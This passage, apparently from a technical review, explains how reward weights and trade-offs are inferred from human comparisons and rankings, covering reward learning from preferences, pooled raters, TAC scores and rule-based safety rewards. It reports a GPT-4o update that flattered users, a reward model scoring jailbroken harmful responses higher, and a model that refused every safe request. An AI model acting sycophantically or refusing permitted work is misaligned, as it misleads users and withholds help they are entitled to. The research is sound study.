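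That makes the learned reward hard to interpret as a trade-off. Delivering a parcel on the best route gets a reward of 0, because a good robot is expected to do that. Rushing towards the vase gets −1.8, and would still get −1.8 if an engineer fitted better brakes that made rushing less dangerous.

The approximation can also affect when the agent stops. Comparing segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, so the program picks one more or less arbitrarily. If that constant gives some loop a positive total reward, the agent will circle forever, and if every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it shouldn't. Knox and colleagues compared training on the learned advantage with choosing the action that has the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total reward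 correctly predicted which approach would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each episode reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Moments that stand out, and labels from scripts

Both models count every step equally, but people may give more weight to dramatic moments. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to produce a reward and an importance weight for each step, and put the weighted sum of the rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The importance weights rose sharply when a simulated ant-like robot turned towards its goal or flipped over. On four maze tasks with human labels, robots trained with the learned reward scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a standard reward network and 59 for the benchmark's own reward.

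But this method could distort an exchange rate. Suppose the designer gives double weight to the smash of a breaking vase, so she chooses as if *b* were 3.6. Her comparisons depend only on the product of importance and reward, so an importance of 2 with a penalty of 1.8 fits them as well as an importance of 1 with a penalty of 3.6. Kim and colleagues use only the reward to train the robot, so how careful it is will depend on how the network happens to split the product. We also can't tell from her choices whether the extra weight is a quirk of attention or something she would endorse.

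Researchers often replace human raters with a script that picks whichever segment has the higher total benchmark reward. Kim and colleagues labelled segments themselves and found frequent disagreements with the script in every group of tasks. In the mazes, for example, the script did not account for which way the robot was heading. On some easy tasks, the standard reward network did better with the script's labels than with human ones, so scripted tests can make a method look better than it is.

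This is indirect evidence about trade-offs, because a robot's heading has more to do with its main task than with a side objective, and the only raters were the researchers. A script that labels trajectories can't account for anything its reward omits. If the reward counts only parcels, the script will always rank A above B, whereas a person watching A would see the two broken objects. Many experiments on choosing questions and on learning several objectives used scripted labels, so they show that a method can recover a known reward, but not that it would have done so from people's answers.

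### Changing the rater instead of the model

If a program's model of how people judge runs is wrong, researchers can look for a better model or try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of changing people's judgements in the delivery-van game: displaying each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, training people to calculate one or the other, and changing only the question people were asked.

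| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Different question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so that method only shows that people can be influenced. The other two methods would work in practice. The researchers think learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Even so, untrained people's answers in the new game fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the partial-return model.

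The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording is easy to change, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van had ended up. The only significant shift was an unintended one towards the regret model.

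Most of the changes also improved the learned rewards. The exception was training people to judge partial return in the same game, which made the rewards worse even though people's answers fitted the model better. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward with the partial-return model.

### Revealing intent or shaping it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. Their experiments can't really test this, because the researchers taught every participant the same reward before asking for comparisons. A designer using her own preferences has no such fixed reward to refer to.

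If she already has a firm exchange rate of 1.8, the wording of the question may do no harm. She picks the rushing clip when asked about immediate outcomes and the braking clip when asked about decisions, and both answers are consistent with 1.8 as long as the program uses the model that matches each question. But some people work out a trade-off only when someone asks, which would explain why Baron's shoppers were so inconsistent and why stated weights respond so little to ranges. Those people may have no settled exchange rate to find, even with a better question.

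Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating such judgements as survey measurements. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they knew they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Raters can also reward answers merely for agreeing with them, which is one way language models learn sycophancy.

A designer could check for this by answering both kinds of question and fitting a separate model to each set of answers. If both give a *b* close to 1.8, the wording probably hasn't shaped her answers much. If one gives 1.8 and the other 3, at least one question has changed more than how she expresses herself, and she should look at the resulting runs before choosing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer because they contain different information. Judging outcomes shows that winning a lottery is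 better than losing, while judging decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of human judgement will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the question applies to both.

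In the worst case, a small error in the model of how a person behaves can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, the researchers construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest error possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because a real person who often steers at 10 degrees will also sometimes steer at 10.1.

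Their reassuring result is a bound on the average error:

average of ‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's. The constant *c* must be positive, and its size depends on how sharply the log-probabilities of actions curve as the reward changes. Requiring a positive *c* roughly rules out people who stop preferring an option as its reward rises and later start preferring it again. This condition often holds, but the researchers give a simple navigation task where it doesn't. They also assume that perfect knowledge of the person would identify a single reward.

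When a program learns from comparisons using a wrong model of the person, the harm depends on the questions as well as on the person. In the delivery robot example, suppose the designer follows the Bradley-Terry model with *b* = 1.8, except that she answers at random 10% of the time, and the program doesn't account for this. If she compares A and B many times, the program infers *b* = 1.77, which is nearly right. If she instead compares two runs that differ only by three breakages, it infers 0.95. Without the random answers she would prefer the careful run 99.6% of the time, but with them she does so only 94.6% of the time, so the program infers that she minds breakages much less than she does.

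In Hong and colleagues' simulations, the reward error shrank as the assumed model of the demonstrator became more accurate. In the grid worlds, the unknown was a trade-off, the value of a goal relative to a closer waypoint, but the demonstrators were programs with built-in biases. Hong and colleagues also collected landings in a spacecraft game from ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error again shrank as the model improved, but the only unknown was the position of the landing pad. These results therefore don't show how accurately the method would infer a real person's trade-offs.

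The kind of mistake also matters. In the simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that mistakes were random made inference much worse when people were short-sighted or had some other bias. Knowing the kind of bias, even without its exact strength, was often enough to improve inference a lot.

### Raters who disagree

With several raters, each person may have a clear exchange rate even though the group has none. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen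 pairs and a reward that can take any value for each option.

Suppose 80% of the raters are couriers with *b* = 1.2, and the other 20% look after fragile equipment and have *b* = 10. Each rater always answers according to her own value of *b*. A run's Borda count here is the average number of the other three runs it beats.

| Run | Beats, for couriers | Beats, for equipment staff | Borda count | Average return |
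|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A wins the Borda count, although it has the lowest average return if a parcel is worth the same to both groups. The equipment staff would give the same answers whether *b* was 3 or 50, so their comparisons can't show how strongly they object to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average returns from such comparisons. They add that ignoring strong preferences isn't always bad, because giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

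A weighted sum can reproduce the Borda ranking here, though it can't reproduce every Borda ranking. Fitting the weights for parcels and breakages to these answers gives a *b* of about 1.48, just low enough for the robot to choose A. The raters' own values average 2.96.

The result also depends on which runs the raters see. If the researchers add two runs with no breakages, one with only five parcels and one with only four, nobody ranks either first. But the equipment staff prefer both to A, so B now wins the Borda count by 4.2 to 4.0. The fitted *b* rises to about 1.59 and the robot switches to B, although no rater's preferences have changed. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a reweighted fit that is robust to adding near-copies of existing options, which is one version of this problem.

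Raters can also gain by lying. If the equipment staff made up 30% of the original group, B would win by 2.3 to 2.1. The couriers could then get A chosen by pretending that B was the worst of the four runs.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that when a reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank one option above another even though every rater prefers the other. This can happen even if each rater's own ranking comes from such a sum. Their alternative voting rule always ranks a unanimously preferred option higher, and it matches all majority preferences whenever some weighted sum can.

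A weighted sum may not be able to match real raters' preferences. For example, none can if most raters put run D first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore let each option's reward deviate from the weighted sum during fitting, and penalise both the deviations and the weighted sum's mistakes. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting weights disagreed with 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than weights from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

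### Mixed instructions

The same pooling problem arises when raters follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless one in the other. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher than the safe one.

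| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmless half only | 4% | 50% |
| Both halves, one score | 25% | 68% |
| Both halves, cautious use of a range of scores | 13% | 66% |

For the last row, they trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response and judged the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution. A response that is very helpful but also harmful gets a wide distribution, so it is judged poorly. The distributions can also show that a dataset mixes objectives. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful half of the data and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for the two halves combined.

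When the dataset records which instruction each rater followed, designers can train a separate reward for each objective, as Dai and colleagues did for helpfulness and harm. The distributions are more useful when the dataset lacks this information, for example because raters interpreted the same instruction differently. They show which responses raters disagree about, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

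## Scoring a reward against a person's rankings, from 2023

Many designers use no model of human judgement. They choose weights, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 22 had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### Thirty experts and four weights

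The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning do it. The task was Hungry Thirsty, a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would describe the task exactly.

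Participants had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The best policy was the right one for 25 of the 30 final rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

The usual mistake, which 25 people made at some point, was to rate how good each situation is. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Although each number looks reasonable, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water drinking forever, because the agent keeps collecting 0.3. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over a run.

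Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning that a reward works with one learning algorithm but fails with others. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward tried by the 22 people who had tested several and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the agent avoided hunger for an average of 28 steps per episode under the discarded reward and 0.2 under the final one. Counting these cases as overfitting is a loose use of the term, since the final reward might have been better with the other two algorithms.

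A larger experiment without people supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave an agreement of 0.07. This low agreement is partly expected, because a different discount factor can change which policy is best. But changing the learning rate gave only 0.11, even though the learning rate can't change which policy is best.

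Trial and error can therefore hide a wrong exchange rate. Suppose an engineer tries *b* = 1.2 on the delivery robot, and the learning algorithm is too weak to find run A. The robot learns run B instead, which satisfies the engineer, and the error appears only when someone switches to a better algorithm.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A designer can avoid this by checking the weights against judgements of trajectories before she trains anything. Where EPIC and STARC need the correct reward, Muslimani and colleagues use a person's ranking. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is Kendall's tau-b again, applied this time to trajectories:

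TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, TAC is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so a score of 0.5 means that the reward and the person rank three quarters of the pairs in the same order.

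The delivery robot's designer ranks the four runs B, A, D, C. The table shows how well each of five values of *b* matches her ranking. It also gives the regret when the robot picks the run it rates highest, first in the open hallway and then with the blocked corridor that rules out B.

| b | Order, best first | TAC | Regret, open hallway | Regret, blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, D, B, C | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0 |
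| 1.2 | A, B, D, C | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.6 | B, A, D, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B, then the rest tied | 0.71 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 3 | B, C, D, A | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With *b* = 3, the robot chooses exactly what the designer wants in the open hallway, but the reward puts half the pairs in the wrong order and scores 0. A reward that ignores breakages scores 0.33, yet it makes the robot break two objects. This happens because TAC counts every pair equally, so swapping the best two runs lowers the score as much as swapping the worst two, whereas a fully trained robot's behaviour depends only on which run comes first.

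The low score for *b* = 3 is still a useful warning, because the robot must choose among the runs it misorders when the corridor is blocked. On A, C and D alone, *b* = 1.2 scores 1 and *b* = 3 scores −1, which agrees with the regret. Muslimani and colleagues want the score to be sensitive to the whole ranking, since an agent that learns while working spends much of its time on policies that are not the best.

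The score is also a poor guide to the size of the error in the weight. Every value of *b* from just above 1.5 to just below 2 scores 1, so a designer who adjusts *b* in small steps within that range would see no change. At 2.01 the score is 0, because A, C and D all change places at *b* = 2.

### Which trajectories to rank

The score depends on what the person ranks, which can include gambles as well as single runs. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, the three certain outcomes rank in the same order whether a crash has a return of −50 or −500. If the person also ranks the policy that crashes one time in ten, and puts it below staying parked, the reward with −50 gets one of the six pairs wrong and scores 0.67, while the reward with −500 gets all six right.

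To get a varied set of runs, the researchers recommend partly training several agents on different rewards and recording what they do. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores based on 1,200, which is encouraging for anyone ranking them by hand. However, a 4 × 4 grid allows much less unforeseen behaviour than a building full of people.

They also prove that rescaling a reward never changes its score, and neither does potential shaping if the compared runs start under the same conditions. That requirement matters because, under the shaped reward that gave the delivery robot points for picking up parcels, a run that begins with three parcels already loaded loses 3 from its return and could drop several places in the ranking.

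### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 practitioners, using Hungry Thirsty and rewards that Booth and colleagues' participants had written. Each practitioner saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos, and then repeatedly chose between two rewards. All of them worked under three conditions.

| Information | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload, 1 to 7 |
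|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, TAC and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance. Participants took about half as long with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time an expert would need to produce the ranking. Two participants disliked the score on its own because it didn't show which trajectories were out of order.

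Simply picking the reward with the higher TAC would have worked well, so the study mainly tests whether TAC predicts training results. The test favoured TAC because the "expert" ranking and the researchers' judgement of which agents were better both used the game's own measure, the number of steps without hunger. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and might reflect concerns that the measure leaves out.

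### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting weights from scratch. A simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags, and its reward is a weighted sum of eight features, including progress towards the pad, changes in speed and tilt, engine use and crashing. The weights in the standard reward differ greatly in scale, so equal weights don't work.

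One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, giving priority to landing on the pad. Eleven new participants saw 15 of these pairs. As they changed the weights, all of them could see each trajectory's return and check whether the preferred one had the higher return. Six of the 11 also saw the TAC score.

Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with TAC and 20% in the group without it. People with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower, with less effort and frustration. The other group could have counted the misordered pairs themselves, so the benefit seems to have come from having one number to improve.

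The groups were very small, however. The standard errors were 0.18 and 0.20, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.042. Five people would produce a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 if one found weights that always worked and the other four found weights that never did. Success also meant only that a leg touched the pad. The study doesn't report whether the landers traded fuel against smoothness as the expert would have, so it provides little evidence about side objectives.

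### Soft-TAC

Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The researchers therefore had a program do the tuning. TAC itself is unsuitable for gradient-based fitting because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps where two runs change places. They replace it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, and minimise

loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(R₁ − R₂))

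Here *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if she preferred the second, and R₁ and R₂ are the trajectories' returns. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. As α grows, each pair's contribution to the average approaches 1 or −1, and the average approaches TAC when the rankings have no ties.

The main practical difference from the Bradley-Terry loss is how much a surprising answer counts. Suppose the program has reached *b* = 1.8, and the designer accidentally ranks a run with three breakages above an otherwise identical run with none. This table shows how strongly each answer moves *b*, before multiplying by the step size, with the parcel weight fixed at 1.

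| Answer | Bradley-Terry loss | Soft-TAC, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "B over A" (correct) | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Three breakages over none (mistaken) | −3.0 | −0.0002 |

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the slip outweighs four correct answers, while Soft-TAC almost ignores it. But Soft-TAC would ignore a sincere answer just as readily if the current weights were badly wrong. Suppose *b* starts at 0, and the designer sincerely prefers four parcels and no breakages to ten parcels and five breakages, since the intended returns are 4 and 1. Soft-TAC moves *b* by only 0.0001, while the Bradley-Terry loss would move it by 5. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that this may look undesirable, but argue that it stops the program from fitting answers that are mistaken or that the features can't explain.

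They prove two theorems about the loss, both in the limit as α goes to infinity. The first assumes that the answers contain no mistakes and that some available reward agrees with all of them. A reward then minimises the loss if and only if it agrees with every answer. For the delivery robot, every *b* between 1.5 and 2 minimises the loss, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer 1.8 to 1.6.

The second theorem allows mistakes. Some pairs can be harder to judge than others, but the chance η of a wrong answer must stay below one half for each pair, and some available reward must order all pairs correctly. For any pair, the losses for the two possible answers add up to 2. If L is the loss for the correct answer, the expected loss is therefore

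(1 − η)·L + η·(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)·L

Since 1 − 2η is positive, the lowest value is still at L = 0, so with unlimited data the mistakes don't change which reward is best. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such guarantee in general, but it uses information about how often a person errs. In the limit, Soft-TAC trades that information for robustness.

Neither theorem applies directly to real training. With infinite α the loss is a step function, which is flat between jumps and gives the program no slope to follow, so the program has to use a finite α. Also, no weighted sum of parcels and breakages matches the rankings of a designer whose favourite run is D.

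### Learned weights in a lander and a racing game

Agents trained on weights that Soft-TAC learned from the 148 lunar-lander comparisons landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the Bradley-Terry loss. The difference was not significant, and agents trained on the game's standard reward landed there 100% of the time. In two simulated robot tasks with neural-network rewards, Soft-TAC did somewhat better than Bradley-Terry on one and about the same on the other, and both did much worse than training on the true reward.

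The clearest differences came from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers wanted three driving styles: fast, aggressive and timid. They kept most of the game's reward weights fixed and learned only one or two for each style.

| Style | Weight | Standard reward | Bradley-Terry loss | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress along the track | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
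| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The fast agent averaged 271 seconds per lap with Soft-TAC's weight, 278 with the other learned weight and 276 with the standard one. The 1,429 comparisons used for the fast agent included some that the reward couldn't fit. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, those comparisons cancelled out the rest, and the weight stopped rising at 0.5. Agents trained with Soft-TAC's aggressive weights collided and left the track more often than those trained with the standard reward, but they didn't overtake significantly more or finish higher. Agents trained with its timid weights collided less and finished further back.

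So the learned weights produced recognisably different drivers. They are much harder to interpret as trade-offs between reward terms, because fitting the same comparisons with two different losses gave progress weights that differ by a factor of 14. Neither weight could be checked against the designer's trade-off, because there wasn't one. The labels for fast driving ranked laps by time alone, and those for the other styles came from measures such as collisions and overtaking attempts.

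### Comparing imagined totals

All these scores and losses require trajectories for someone to rank, and in some settings producing them is slow or dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues addressed this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) with a program that learns a model of how the environment works and uses it to construct hypothetical behaviour. The user then labels that behaviour with rewards.

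Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill's pandemic comparisons belong to a method that needs no such model, because people compare only feature totals. It is called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS) and has two stages:

1. Two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as the stakeholder and one as the facilitator. They list objectives, drop any that nobody could measure from the available observations, and write code for the rest as features. The language model also estimates the range of each feature's total over a whole run.
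2. A program draws random totals from those ranges and asks for comparisons between pairs on which the plausible weights disagree. Each pair differs in at most two features. The program then fits the weights to the answers.

The researchers tested EARS on three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each simulation had two alternative true rewards. The researchers used TAC to measure how closely a learned reward's ranking of trajectories matched the true reward's, because training an agent on every candidate reward would have taken a lot of computation.

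The first stage mattered a great deal. When the program drew totals for the raw observations instead of the designed features, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. Many raw observations are unrelated to any objective, and the program wasted questions on them.

### Descriptions against comparisons

An alternative to EARS is to describe the goal in words and have a language model write the reward. The researchers compared the two methods using an ordinary description, like one a careful stakeholder might write, and a detailed one that included the exact exchange rates. The detailed description came from a language model that had seen the true reward's code. In one version of EARS, a language model read the same description and answered the comparisons. In another, the researchers used the true reward to generate 2,000 answers and made about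 a tenth of them wrong. The table gives TAC scores for the detailed description and for the 2,000 answers.

| True reward | Language model writes the reward | EARS, answers based on the description | EARS, answers from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a political cost for needless tightening | 0.14 at most | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Pandemic, without that cost | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Insulin, putting health first | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
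| Insulin, minimising cost | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Highway, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Having a language model write the reward directly as code worked best when there was nothing to trade off, as with average speed. It did badly on the first pandemic reward, even though the description stated every trade-off correctly. Having the model answer comparisons based on the same description worked better there, and much better on the first insulin reward. Applying a stated trade-off to two concrete outcomes may be easier for a language model than turning it into code with the right units.

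EARS did clearly worse in one case, the other highway reward, which combines speed, following distance and smooth driving. With the ordinary description, the directly written reward scored 0.27 and EARS scored about 0, no better than a random ranking. The goal in that description is "a sweet spot where traffic moves fast but the ride remains smooth", while in the true reward following distance has a tenth of the weight of the other two terms. A reader couldn't infer that ratio from the description. The missing ratio can't fully explain the low score, though, because EARS scored only 0.20 with the detailed description, which includes the ratio.

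Words seem to convey priorities better than ratios. In the ordinary description for the second insulin reward, the patient must survive "whatever the cost". The true reward has a penalty of 10 trillion for a death and 0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding even a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth about 31,000 units. The description is close enough to this, and EARS scored 0.89 with it. Similarly, Hwang and colleagues' written instructions for a household robot mostly conveyed which objective came first.

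No people took part in the EARS experiments. Random totals can describe outcomes that no policy could produce, and the researchers leave open whether stakeholders could judge them sensibly. The simulated answers also had an advantage over a person's, because they came from a stand-in fitted to the true reward's ranking of the evaluation trajectories. The researchers used the stand-in because the true reward can't score imagined totals directly.

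In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model leads each user through a conversation in which she criticises examples of an agent's behaviour and works out what she wants. A second language model uses the conversation to judge new trajectories on her behalf. In studies with 30 participants, its judgements were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation. These judgements serve as the reward, which has no explicit weights, so a user has to test it on pairs of trajectories to find out how it trades one objective against another, as she would with a neural network.

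## Fitted weights in the rewards of language models, from 2024

For several years, the rewards used to train language models had no explicit weights either. Developers applied Christiano and colleagues' method to text, using a neural network that gives each whole response a single number. If the network scores a friendly but vague answer above a blunt and accurate one, nobody can look up how much friendliness contributed to the score.

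From 2024, some developers put named terms back into the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form. A rubric is a list of criteria *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where *s* is the response's score on one criterion, usually from another language model acting as a grader. This is the familiar weighted sum, with a language model measuring the features. The criteria are sentences, and Shan and Shao point out that their wording can affect the scores. A vague criterion can therefore change what the reward encourages even if its weight stays the same.

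### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

An early example came from OpenAI, where Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a model to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. They kept an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and added a weighted sum of features φᵢ that describe how the response handles the request:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

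A written policy specifies whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or, for people at risk of self-harm, decline with empathy. The researchers split the policy into yes/no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". A grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and these probabilities are features. Other features are the probabilities that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. There are 20 features for brief refusals, 23 for empathetic ones and 18 for compliance.

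People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest 44%. To fit the weights, they used no human comparisons at all:

1. A language model writes four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these are an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content.
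2. The written policy puts the four in order.
3. A program adjusts the weights to minimise a hinge loss, the average of max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)) over all pairs.

The loss is zero when every response scores at least 1 point higher than any response the policy ranks below it. Suppose a user asks for malware. The helpfulness model scores working code at 3, a refusal with a lecture at 1.5 and a short, polite refusal at 1, while the policy ranks them in the reverse order. Penalties of 1.5 for lecturing and 4 for disallowed content give zero loss. So do penalties of 15 and 40, because the policy ranks the responses without specifying how much better one is than another. The researchers' program shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so it tends towards smaller penalties.

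The penalty needed depends on the helpfulness model. If that model scored the malware 6 instead of 3, a penalty of 4 would leave the malware with the highest total. The fitted weights therefore reflect how large the penalties must be to outweigh one particular helpfulness model's scores, and a developer who replaces that model should fit them again.

Before training, Mu and colleagues checked how often the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. This check resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient but ignores pairs in which both responses are flawed. About 300 prompts per type of response were enough for a low error rate.

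### Safety against needless refusals

After training, researchers on the team judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward used in training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and weighted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

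The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it has its own built-in trade-off between them. Human feedback produced the best model in the table if one percentage point of disallowed answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as one percentage point of needless refusals.

The lead over the helpfulness-only model is also barely larger than its standard error, but only 70 of the 353 prompts in this test called for a refusal. The rules clearly reduced disallowed content on 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, where 96% of the answers from the model trained with rules had none, compared with 69% for the helpfulness-only model.

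The helpfulness score keeps a weight of 1, so multiplying the rule weights by ten makes the rules count ten times as much relative to helpfulness, whereas multiplying every weight by ten would not change how responses rank. Mu and colleagues tried scaling the rule weights on smaller models, using weights they set by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content.

| Rule weights | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
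|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 77% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 3% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 68% |

(The paper's appendix swaps the first two column headings, as its text shows.) The fitted weights gave the fewest needless refusals but the most disallowed content. The written policy ranks responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't specify how many needless refusals are as bad as one unsafe answer to another user.

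The first model that the researchers trained on human feedback refused every safe request in their test. They had asked annotators for varied responses, but only a third of the data on safe requests included a refusal as a bad example. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored them almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons. The researchers fixed the data by adding stock refusals as bad examples, and the figures for human feedback above come from the fixed version.

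This approach suits policies that people can write as clear rules. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggest leaving those to human feedback.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A well-chosen weight can become too small when developers add other terms to the reward. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each shapes how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which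 had been holding sycophancy in check".

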